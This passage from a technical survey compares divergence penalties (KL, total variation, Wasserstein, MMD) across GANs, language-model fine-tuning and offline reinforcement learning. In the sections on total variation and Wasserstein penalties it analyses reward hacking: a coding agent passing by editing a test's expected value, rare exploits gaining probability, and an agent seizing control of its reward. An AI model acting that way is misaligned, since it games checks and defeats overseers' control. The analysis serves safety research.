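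This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a perfectly flat discriminator exists, because a few steps of training may not produce it. Fedus and colleagues did see the fit worsen when they updated the discriminator 100 times per generator update instead of 1, 5 or 10, as Arjovsky and Bottou would expect. The fit could also worsen in higher dimensions.

The same experiments also tested the gradient penalty separately from the Wasserstein distance. WGAN-GP, an improved version of WGAN, replaces clipping with this penalty, which increases the critic's loss when its slope differs from 1 at points between real and generated images. Fedus and colleagues added the penalty to a standard GAN. Training became more stable and less sensitive to settings, and results on real images were similar to WGAN-GP's with fewer discriminator updates. Much of the benefit therefore came from restraining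 the slope, regardless of which divergence the loss was supposed to represent.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven kinds of GAN the same network design, tried 100 settings for each, and retrained each with its best setting 50 times. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which compare the features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images. Lower scores are better.

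| Method | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with log(1 − D) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| GAN with −log D | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any method consistently beat the GAN with −log D. In their table, WGAN with weight clipping does have a lower, and therefore better, average score on all four datasets, by a wide margin on faces and very slightly on digits. But good settings for WGAN transferred less reliably between datasets, and with a small tuning budget the differences between methods were not statistically meaningful. Even the log(1 − D) loss learned something on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a vanished gradient. The study used one fairly small architecture, so the ranking at larger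 scale is unknown.

### Critics that miss the distance

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* that WGANs work worse when they estimate the Wasserstein distance more accurately, the opposite of what we would expect if they worked by minimising that distance. They also computed the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 images, which was 41.21. After 300,000 updates, the WGAN-GP critic's estimates were about ten times too small, even after correcting for its slope. Estimating the distance is harder in real training, because the generator keeps changing and the critic typically gets at most ten updates before each change.

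The team also trained a generator with a different critic, which accurately measured the distance between batches of real and generated images. The resulting faces were blurry, while WGAN-GP's looked realistic. One reason is that the distance between small batches poorly estimates the distance between whole distributions. In d dimensions, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) with n samples, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. The true distance between a 20-dimensional normal distribution and itself is zero, but the team extrapolated that bringing the measured distance between two batches from it down to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

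Batch distances also give a generator that outputs actual photographs from the dataset a worse score, on average, than one that outputs blurred averages of clusters of photographs. The underlying distance compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor measure of how alike they look. Stanczuk and colleagues also found that WGAN-GP's loss did not fall as its images improved. This weakens the 2017 claim about loss curves, at least for the version of WGAN that people went on to use.

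### GANs since 2025

*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) still reports the usual intuition that WGAN trains more stably because the Wasserstein distance is weaker, meaning that distributions can converge under it more easily. The strongest recent GANs take a different approach. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) score each generated image relative to a real one and penalise the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images. On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, this GAN produced all 1,000, compared with 693 for the classic loss with the same penalties. With the penalty on real images alone, training diverged under either loss.

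A steady slope can also become a drawback. WGAN-GP encourages the critic to keep a slope of 1 even when the generator is already perfect, which pushes the generator away from the solution. A penalty that favours zero slope lets the generator stay there. Earlier work had shown that, for the classic loss, such penalties approximate adding noise to the images, so they closely resemble the remedy that Arjovsky and Bottou proposed.

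Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Flow Models* that GANs fell out of favour because they were unstable and hard to scale, and that recent work has revived interest in them. They attribute part of the instability to the generator drifting among the many mappings from random numbers to images that give the same distribution, a problem separate from overlap. They add a loss term for the squared distance between each random input and the image it becomes, and reduce its weight during training. This term uses optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, to pick out one mapping, while an ordinary adversarial loss compares real and generated images.

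Discriminators also help to compress diffusion models, which build an image in many steps, into models that need only a few. The survey *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes a range of such methods. One common approach trains the fast student to minimise KL(student ‖ teacher). Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* that gradients are more likely to explode or vanish when the student has only one step, which they attribute mainly to low overlap between student and teacher. As part of their solution, they give the student a better starting point by first training it adversarially on the teacher's outputs so that it covers more of them. They then match the two distributions more closely.

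### What carries over to policies

A GAN's generator usually starts far from the real images, with no overlap between the two distributions, and training has only samples from each to work with. The generator therefore needs a loss that decreases as it gets closer to the real images, even before the distributions overlap. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts with the policy equal to the reference, where every divergence is zero, and the probability of any response can be computed under both. The penalty has to keep the policy from moving to bad behaviour, so it must be large enough there to outweigh the reward.

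This changes which properties of a divergence are useful. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite and symmetric, which sounds attractive beside a KL that can be infinite. But as a penalty it would be far too weak:

| Policy's probability for a new response | Reference's probability | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats | Jensen–Shannon, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 0.0035 |
| 1% | 0 | infinite | 0.0035 |
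| 100% | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, so at β = 0.05 the penalty can never exceed 0.035 points of reward, even if the policy's outputs have no overlap with the reference's. This saturation harms a GAN by removing the gradient, whereas in policy training it limits how heavily bad behaviour can be penalised. An infinite KL is useless for training a GAN because it stays infinite as the images improve, but as a penalty it rules out any policy that incurs it.

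The vanishing-gradient argument from GANs mostly does not apply to KL penalties, because a correctly computed penalty needs no discriminator and puts more weight on a new response the rarer it is under the reference. The penalty does much less to restore behaviour that the policy has dropped. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) points out, for video generators, that KL(student ‖ teacher) is an average over the student's own samples, so it cannot bring back a kind of output that the student no longer produces. For the same reason, a KL penalty cannot bring back clarifying questions once a policy has stopped asking them.

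The GAN results apply more directly in two cases. First, robot policies with very narrow Gaussians resemble the parallel-lines example, because a tiny gap between actions can produce an enormous KL. Second, when a discriminator estimates the divergence, as with the occupancy penalties described earlier, it can distinguish the policy from the reference almost perfectly if they barely overlap. The estimated ratio then depends heavily on how long the discriminator trained and what constraints were placed on it.

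The original argument for the Wasserstein distance does not apply to language. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, on a finite set of outcomes, a sequence of distributions converges in Wasserstein distance exactly when it converges in Jensen–Shannon divergence. Responses with a length limit form a finite set, and two softmax policies always overlap on it. The Wasserstein distance could still treat a switch to a similar response as a smaller change than a switch to a very different one, but this helps a safety penalty only if the measure of similarity separates harmless responses from harmful ones. The wrong measure can lead to bad results, as it did with the blurry faces.

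## Total variation and Wasserstein penalties on policies

KL, chi-squared and the Rényi divergences above order 1 all become infinite when a policy produces a response the reference never produces. Total variation never exceeds 1, and the Wasserstein distance never exceeds the largest distance between two responses. Because both are bounded, a penalty based on either can't grow without limit and ruin training, but a large enough reward will always outweigh it.

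For policies, total variation equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

> TV(π, π_ref) = ½ Σ | π(y) − π_ref(y) |

In the example where training raises one response's probability to 1%, the total variation distance is 0.0099 if the reference probability q is 10⁻⁴, and 0.010 if q is 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹² or zero. Unlike KL, it hardly changes as the response becomes rarer under the reference policy.

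### A penalty that ignores rarity

Suppose training maximises expected reward minus β times total variation. Starting from the reference, moving a small probability ε from response b to response a changes expected reward by ε · (r(a) − r(b)) and raises total variation by ε. The move pays whenever

> r(a) − r(b) > β

Under a total variation penalty with weight β, the benefit of moving probability from response b to response a does not depend on a's reference probability. The penalty per unit of probability moved also never rises, so if moving a little helps, moving all of b's probability helps most. The best policy therefore moves all the probability from every response that scores more than β below the top one to the top one. Other responses within β of the top score keep their reference probabilities.

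When β = 0.05 and one response scores 1 while all others score 0, the best policy under a total variation penalty gives that response every time, whether its reference probability is 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹² or zero. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives it with probability 99.8%, 0.05% and zero, respectively.

No β lets training adopt a correct answer that the reference gives 1% of the time while rejecting an equally high-scoring exploit that the reference gives once in a trillion. When β is below 1, the policy always gives the high-scoring response, and when β is above 1, it stays at the reference. If rewards have no upper limit, there is no best policy, because the penalty can never exceed β.

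### Only the best-scoring actions gain

A hard limit on total variation has a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises expected reward while keeping its total variation from the reference, measured over its whole future, below a limit c. They prove that any action the agent takes more often than the reference must be reward-optimal, meaning no other action leads to a higher expected reward. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

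The proof is an exchange argument:

1. Suppose the agent has raised the probability of an action that is not reward-optimal.
2. Take a small probability ε away from a sequence of actions that begins with it and that the agent also takes more often than the reference does. This brings the agent closer to the reference.
3. Give that ε to a sequence that begins with a better action and continues optimally. This moves the agent away from the reference by at most as much as step 2 brought it closer.
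4. Total variation has not risen, but expected reward has, so the original policy was not the best one within the limit.

If the reward-optimal behaviour is to seize control of the reward, an agent with a total variation limit just above 1% could copy people 99% of the time and seize control the other 1%, even if people never would. Any finite KL limit rules this out if the reference policy gives seizing control zero probability, but a softmax reference never gives any action zero probability.

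For language models, the comparison is therefore closer. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 1% probability gives a KL of only 0.082 nats, which a loose KL limit would also allow. The limits differ more clearly when both are loose enough for useful learning. Raising a correct answer from 1% to 99% requires a total variation of 0.98 or a KL of 4.5 nats. If the same limits apply to another prompt, a one-in-a-million exploit could reach 98% under the total variation limit and 37% under the KL limit. For a one-in-a-trillion exploit, the figures are 98% and 18%. Neither limit is safe, but the KL limit is stricter for exploits that are rarer under the reference policy.

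A total variation limit of c guarantees that no event's probability changes by more than c, so if rewards span a range R, the average of any reward changes by at most R · c. With a true reward between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.02 of true reward on average, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. Because the guarantee is additive, it is weak for rare disasters. Guaranteeing that a disaster's probability stays below one in ten thousand requires a limit below one in ten thousand, which also prevents any correct answer's probability from rising by more than 0.01 percentage points.

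### Limits on single steps

That guarantee is useful when rewards are bounded and the policy changes little, and both conditions can hold within a single training step. Training code often makes several updates from one batch of responses, so the current policy drifts from the copy that generated them. PPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training, limits the drift by ignoring an update once a sampled token's probability ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

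*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the probability ratio is the wrong thing to limit. PPO blocks raising a token's probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², a ratio of 100, although this moves only about 1% of the total probability. It allows lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, although this moves 19%. The paper's method, DPPO, instead blocks an update if the sampled token's probability has already changed by more than a threshold and the update would increase that change.

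They justify this with a lower bound on improvement. If no reward exceeds ξ in absolute value, responses have at most T tokens, and D is the largest total variation at any token, then

> true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

The bound supports the choice of total variation better than the choice of threshold. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 tokens, D would have to stay below 0.00007 to keep the last term under 0.01. At a typical DPPO threshold of 0.15, the last term could reach about 45,000. A second bound uses the average total variation summed along the response, and is tighter for long responses.

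The experiments are more persuasive. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should reach 100%. Methods with no limit on drift collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%. To find which updates destabilised training, the team took an unstable method and blocked only those updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, even though such updates never exceeded about 0.5% of the total. In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing PPO's ratio limit for tokens below 10% probability sped up learning.

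DPPO's tolerance for rare tokens helps exploration but would be dangerous in a penalty against a trusted reference. At a threshold of 0.15, a one-in-a-million token can reach a probability of 15% before DPPO blocks it. The next batch is then sampled from the new policy, and DPPO measures further change from there. Actual steps are far smaller, but DPPO doesn't add them up, so it cannot replace a limit on total drift. *Rethinking the Trust Region* also covers ordinary RLHF, where DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO. Optimising an imperfect reward model faster is not always an improvement, but the resulting model also did very well on AlpacaEval 2.0, an external benchmark. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO is also limited by using the same threshold at every token position.

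### Smooth penalties on each step

In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced DPPO's abrupt cutoff with a smooth penalty on the squared change in each token's probability. They also tried total variation as the penalty and worked out why it behaves badly. This penalty multiplies a token's update by one of two numbers, depending on whether the update moves the token's probability away from its old value or back towards it. The pull is therefore as strong after a tiny shift as after a huge one.

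In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the squared penalty (called DRPO) matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings, and penalties based on total variation or forward KL did worse. They conclude that the gradient a penalty produces matters more than which divergence it uses. They credit most of DRPO's gain to its ability to reverse an update once a token has moved too far.

The reported settings don't fit that explanation. DRPO multiplies an update that moves away from the old policy by 1 − (shift in probability)/δ, and the experiments used δ = 12.5. No probability can shift by more than 1, so the multiplier never falls below 0.92 and the update never reverses. At the same δ, the two multipliers for total variation are 0.96 and 1.04. Either the code scales δ differently from the paper or these penalties were all very weak. Against a fixed reference, a squared-change penalty would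 penalise rare behaviour even less than total variation does, since raising a new response to 1% gives a squared change of about 0.0001.

### Wasserstein penalties depend on distance

The Wasserstein distance counts how far probability moves as well as how much. Moving a small probability ε from response b to response a costs at most ε times the distance between them, so the test becomes

> r(a) − r(b) > β · distance(a, b)

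If every pair of different responses is one unit apart, this is the total variation test again.

*Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for policies with finitely many actions. The best update moves each action's old probability to the action with the highest advantage minus β times its distance from the original action. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average. The paper's example is a small grid world where a player moves left or right and picks up a prize. The distance between left and right is set to 1, and the distance from either to "pick up" is set to 4. With the same numerical limit on each update, the Wasserstein version could switch from left to right in several squares at once and the KL version in only one, so the Wasserstein version found the best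 route sooner.

They also give a softer version, which spreads each action's probability over several destinations. The share that moves from action j to action i is proportional to

> exp( λ · ( advantage of i / β − distance(i, j) ) )

where a larger λ makes the result closer to the hard version. Even here, how rare action i was under the old policy has no effect on how much probability it attracts from other actions.

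Under a Wasserstein penalty, the choice of distance can determine which behaviour the policy adopts. Suppose a coding agent can gain one point either by rewriting a faulty function or by changing the number that a test expects. If the rewrite is three units from the agent's usual behaviour and the changed number is one unit away, then at β = 0.5 the penalties are 1.5 and 0.5. The net rewards are −0.5 and 0.5, so the policy cheats by changing the test. Swapping the two distances reverses the outcome.

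Physical actions have a more natural distance. If two Gaussian policies for a robot both have a standard deviation of 0.001 and their means are 0.1 apart, the KL is 5,000 nats and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The Wasserstein penalty's finiteness is an advantage here because the penalty stays proportional to the change in movement, however overconfident the reference is. It would still pull the robot towards the reference's mean, even where that mean is wrong.

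### A Wasserstein penalty for language models

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to next-token probabilities. In its opening example, a model has to name the animal in a picture of a small cat using a vocabulary of "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". The reference mostly answers "cat", one trained policy mostly "kitten", and another mostly "table". KL blows up for both trained policies, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for "kitten", as a person would expect.

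The distance between two tokens is the straight-line distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the reference model. At each position in a response, the method then works as follows:

1. It builds a table with the entry exp(−λ · distance) for each pair of tokens, with λ = 100.
2. It rescales the rows so that their sums match the policy's next-token probabilities, then the columns so that they match the reference's, and repeats. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm. The finished table is a plan for moving one distribution onto the other.
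3. The rescaling also yields a price for each token, which is high if the policy gives the token more probability than the reference can supply from nearby. The code subtracts β times the price of the sampled token from the reward.

The printed formula for the price has the wrong sign compared with its derivation, but this is probably a misprint, since the measured prices rise with KL. The price is the correct derivative of the distance for the choice of the current token. It omits a term that varies with the text so far, so it doesn't exactly account for how earlier tokens led to a high-distance position.

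A full table of distances between every pair of tokens would be too large, so the team made two approximations. They stored each token's distances to only its 512 nearest neighbours and set all other distances to infinity. At each position, they used the 128 most probable tokens from each policy plus the sampled one, and grouped the rest together. Training took 2.5% longer than with KL, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

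These shortcuts weaken the claim that the penalty stays well defined under any mismatch. If a policy moves to a token that has no likely neighbour under the reference, no finite plan exists, and the penalty depends on the small constants the code adds to avoid division by zero. The same could happen to many ordinary token pairs. In the trained models, the ten most likely next tokens for summaries were on average 3.6 to 3.8 units apart. At λ = 100, distances of that size give table entries below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Higher precision would avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't state which precision the code used.

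### Comparing seven penalties

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) had already compared divergences for language models in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, where they trained models towards a target distribution that already included the desired preferences. They found that no divergence was best for everything, but Jensen–Shannon balanced alignment and diversity well and often beat forward KL by a wide margin. However, as a penalty against a reference, Jensen–Shannon is still too weak to outweigh more than a small reward.

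Also in 2023, Wang, Jiang and colleagues extended DPO to other divergences in a method called f-DPO. DPO's reward formula contains the term β · log z, where z is the probability ratio. For Jensen–Shannon, this term becomes β · log(2z/(z + 1)), which stays below about 0.69β. There is no usable formula for total variation, because its derivative takes only two values, one for z above 1 and another for z below 1, so responses with very different rewards can't be told apart.

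Na and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that includes a Wasserstein penalty. They trained the language model Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations, and tuned β separately for each penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's responses to those of the reference and to those of the KL-trained model. It also gives scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of ten.

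| Penalty | Summaries, vs reference | Summaries, vs KL | Dialogue, vs reference | Dialogue, vs KL | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – | 4.000 |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 | 4.247 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 | 4.197 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 | 4.256 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 | 4.072 |
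| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 | 4.144 |
| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 | 4.272 |

The Wasserstein penalty ranks first in every column. Each win rate comes from five draws of 50 prompts, which gives 250 judgments and a standard error of about three points. The penalty's lead over KL on the 2-billion-parameter model is probably not due to chance in the judging. But the five repeats used new prompts with the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

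The Wasserstein penalty's lead over KL is smaller in other experiments. Its win rate against KL was 0.532 with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is within the noise, and 0.560 with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.79% with the Wasserstein penalty, 8.32% with KL and 7.84% before reinforcement learning.

Some of the team's own checks make it less clear that similarity of meaning produced the gain. Running the Sinkhorn algorithm for 30 rounds instead of 10 should give a more accurate distance, but it lowered the win rate on summaries from 0.608 to 0.536. With five rounds, the win rate was 0.328. Using embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter model to train the smaller one lowered it to 0.556. The Wasserstein and KL penalties also had a correlation of 0.92 during training, and the Wasserstein penalty was usually milder after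 scaling.

The comparison doesn't include a run with no penalty, which would have helped to show whether the advantage came from leniency. This gap matters particularly for dialogue, where forward KL beat ordinary KL with β at 0.0001, the smallest value the team tried. The team also didn't test for reward hacking, for example by training for longer and checking whether the judge's ratings fell while the reward kept rising. The results show that the Wasserstein penalty can produce slightly better small models, but they are not evidence that it prevents rare, harmful behaviour.

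### Why the other penalties did badly

Na and colleagues attribute the poor results of forward KL and total variation on summaries to the tendency of penalties built from probability ratios to explode. This explanation is odd for total variation, which never exceeds 1. It is also odd given that chi-squared came second, since it reacts far more strongly to large ratios.

The problem seems to be how training applied the penalties. For each sampled token, the published formula subtracts from the reward a per-token penalty whose average equals the divergence. Training then treats this penalty as fixed, although it changes with the policy. This makes no difference for KL, but for the other penalties the update no longer reduces the divergence, as also happened when k3 was put in the reward. The table compares each per-token penalty with the correct weight, before multiplying by β. As before, positive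 numbers make the token less likely.

| Penalty | Charge: policy 1%, reference 10⁻⁶ | Correct weight | Charge: policy 10⁻⁶, reference 1% | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 9.2 | 9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Forward KL | −0.0009 | 1.0 | 92,103 | −9,999 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6,922 | −8.5 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 19,602 | −198 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 | −0.5 |
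| Chi-squared | 9,998 | 19,998 | 9,998 | −2.0 |

Na and colleagues are right that the values explode, but for total variation this happens only where the policy has nearly dropped a token to which the reference gives high probability. The penalty then has the wrong sign, so it pushes the token's probability down further. Milder cases are common enough to matter. If the policy gives a token 1% probability and the reference gives it 50%, the total variation penalty is 24.5, when the correct weight is −0.5. Forward KL has the wrong sign in both the extreme and the milder cases, so it drives the policy away from the reference.

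If the code follows the published formula, only KL and Wasserstein had suitable gradients. The comparison between those two is still informative, but the rest of the ranking is weak evidence about the other divergences. A fair test would use the correct weights from the table. Even then, total variation would put a weight of 0.5 on any new behaviour, however rare.

### Does a small distance mean little harm?

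There is little reason to expect harmful changes to be far from the reference policy's behavior in embedding space. Training tends to place tokens close together when they appear in similar contexts, as opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" often do. Different numbers often appear in similar contexts too, although a dose of 50 milligrams may kill a patient who needs 5.

Comparing one token at a time makes this worse. Suppose a policy writes "always" where the reference would write "not", as in "you should not mix these chemicals". The two distributions differ at that position, but both models then continue from the same altered text and may agree on every remaining word, in which case the whole penalty is β times the distance between the two tokens. With the β of 0.05 that the team used for summaries and a typical distance of 3.6, the penalty is 0.18 points. An ordinary change of wording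 between tokens equally far apart gets the same penalty. KL doesn't measure meaning either, but its penalty would be larger if the reference almost never wrote "always" there.

Na and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, to check whether their penalty tracks meaning. More similar responses tended to have a lower Wasserstein penalty, with a correlation of 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue. These correlations are stronger than KL's 0.17 and 0.02, but the Wasserstein penalty still accounts for less than 5% of the variation in similarity, and similarity is a poor guide to harm.

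A distance between whole responses could work better if people or a trained model judged how much worse one response is than another. But the penalty would then rely on accurate judgments of behaviour the judge has rarely seen, which is the same weakness that makes a reward model exploitable. A developer who had a reliable judge of harm could instead subtract its score from the reward.

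## Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions during training. This suits fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The dataset records what an earlier controller, the behaviour policy, did in each state, along with the resulting reward and next state. It contains nothing about actions the behaviour policy never took, so many offline methods penalise the learned policy for moving away from the behaviour policy. Several teams have compared KL with other penalties on the same simulated robots, and they disagree about which works best.

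### How value errors grow

Most offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, often 0.99. For every recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

> target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the learned policy would take there. Computing one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. The dataset contains s′ but may have no example of a′ in that state, in which case Q(s′, a′) is a guess.

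*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains why these guesses do so much damage. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high Q-values, including those that the network overestimates. An online learner would try such an action, get a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate. Because an offline learner can't try the action, the overestimate remains and passes into the targets for earlier states.

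Suppose the policy always finds an unseen action that the network overrates by one point. Each round of targets carries over the previous round's error and adds to it, and with γ = 0.99 the estimates settle 99 points too high. If the network instead overrates unseen actions by 2% of their value, each round multiplies the values by 0.99 × 1.02, which is more than 1, so the estimates grow without limit.

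In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative while its Q-values were enormous, and a larger dataset did not fix the problem. Yet unconstrained training often did well on data from a random policy, which tries every kind of action. The failure therefore seems to depend more on which actions are missing from the data than on how much data there is.

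### Matching the data or staying inside it

A distribution constraint keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to the behaviour policy's, as a KL penalty does. A support constraint only forbids actions that the behaviour policy never takes, or takes with probability below a threshold ε. The learned policy can choose freely among the remaining actions.

KL penalties and support constraints differ most when the behaviour policy is random. If it picks evenly among 100 actions, the data show how good each one is, but a KL penalty still penalises a policy that always chooses the best one, because its KL divergence from the behaviour policy is 4.6 nats. A support constraint allows that policy without penalty.

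Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, gives a sharper example called lineworld. An agent on a line has to reach a goal to its right. Between the start and the goal, the behaviour policy takes the wrong action 90% of the time. If the goal is ten steps away, a policy that copies the data makes ten correct moves in a row once in ten billion attempts. Because both actions appear in the data at every state, an agent under a support constraint can learn to go right every time.

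Weakening the distribution penalty would free the agent to go right, but Kumar argues that it causes trouble in the states to the left of the start. One action never appears in the data there, and a weak penalty lets the agent choose it because its value is overestimated. No single penalty strength works, because some states need a strong penalty and others need a weak one.

This argument does not apply to an exact KL, because its penalty on the missing action is infinite even when β is small enough to allow the correct moves. In practice, the reference is a network fitted to the data, which gives the missing action a small positive probability. If that probability is 10⁻⁶, always taking the missing action gives a KL of 13.8 nats, while always taking the correct action gives 2.3. One β can block the first and allow the second only if the value error is less than six times the real gain, and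 bootstrapping can easily produce larger errors. With chi-squared, the two divergences are about a million and 9, so a suitable β exists even for much larger value errors.

Kumar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for support constraints, based on a two-part bound on the final error. The first part grows with how much more often the allowed policies visit some states than those states appear in the data, and the second grows with how much is lost by excluding the best policy. Raising ε shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, if the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach makes up 0.1% of the data, the first part includes a factor of about 99,000.

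### BEAR and the kernel distance

Kumar and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm named BEAR. It measures the gap between two policies with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel k. The kernel scores the similarity of two actions, from 1 for identical actions down towards 0 for very different ones. Then

> MMD² = average k within the policy + average k within the data − 2 × average k between them

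With unlimited samples and a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it constrains the whole distribution and not just its support. BEAR estimates it from about four or five sampled actions on each side, too few to show how probability is spread. In simulations with ten samples or fewer, a uniform distribution over a Gaussian's range could score slightly closer to that Gaussian than a second batch from the Gaussian itself did. MMD therefore behaves roughly like a support constraint only because it is estimated so crudely from so few samples.

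MMD² also never exceeds 2 with such a kernel, so a fixed penalty on it has the same weakness as one on total variation. BEAR instead raises the penalty weight whenever the average MMD is above a threshold of 0.05.

The experiments used simulated walking and running robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), with a million recorded steps from a random, partly trained or fully trained policy. On the medium-quality data from partly trained policies, BEAR beat imitation, unconstrained training and an earlier constrained method called BCQ. Replacing MMD with KL inside BEAR worked well for HalfCheetah on this data but failed badly for Hopper and Walker2d, where Q-values tended to diverge. Extensive tuning made KL stable on those two robots, but its returns were still lower than MMD's.

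### BRAC finds little difference

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same choice more systematically. Tucker co-wrote both papers. Their framework, BRAC, makes it possible to change the penalty while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. For each of the same four robots, they collected five datasets of a million steps from a partly trained policy, one without added noise and four with different kinds of noise. They tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths for every method on every robot, and kept the best combination.

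The table averages their returns over the five datasets. In the last four rows, the penalty also enters the value targets, so the policy takes future penalties into account.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| Imitation | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| MMD | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
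| KL, using a fitted behaviour policy | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| KL, using a discriminator | 2,411 | 6,193 | 1,908 | 3,147 |
| Wasserstein, using a discriminator | 2,487 | 5,987 | 1,957 | 2,795 |

The MMD penalty scores 5% higher than KL on Ant, KL scores 17% higher than MMD on Hopper, and the two are within about 2% of each other on the other two robots. The Wasserstein penalty scores lower than ordinary KL on all four robots, but estimating KL with a discriminator also lowers its score on two of them, so the estimation method may explain part of the gap. All four penalties beat BEAR, whose Hopper average includes one zero from a run that overflowed.

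Wu and colleagues conclude that their experiments do not support the argument for matching supports. They also briefly tried two divergences designed for that purpose and saw no clear benefit. They suggest that noise in the behaviour policy mostly leads the robot to new states and adds little variety to the actions taken in any one state. When the data contain little variety of action in each state, staying inside the support is nearly the same as matching the distribution. They expect the distinction to matter more in problems with fewer states.

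Another result weakens the BEAR paper's explanation of why the method works. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with its recommended threshold, the penalty weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the constraint. BEAR was in effect using a large MMD penalty, and a fixed weight worked slightly better than the rising one.

### BRAC+ and mixed data

Both studies used data from one policy at a time, apart from some noise and random actions. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) found in *BRAC+* that MMD can fail on data that combine several policies.

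Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer one unit left around an obstacle and half steer one unit right. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a policy that always goes left has an MMD² of 0.43 from the data. A policy that always drives straight into the obstacle has an MMD² of 0.35, so MMD ranks it closer to the data. KL is 0.69 nats for the first policy and infinite for the second. A Laplacian kernel of the same width ranks the policies correctly (0.43 and 0.83), but Zhang and colleagues plot a different mixture where MMD fails with that kernel too.

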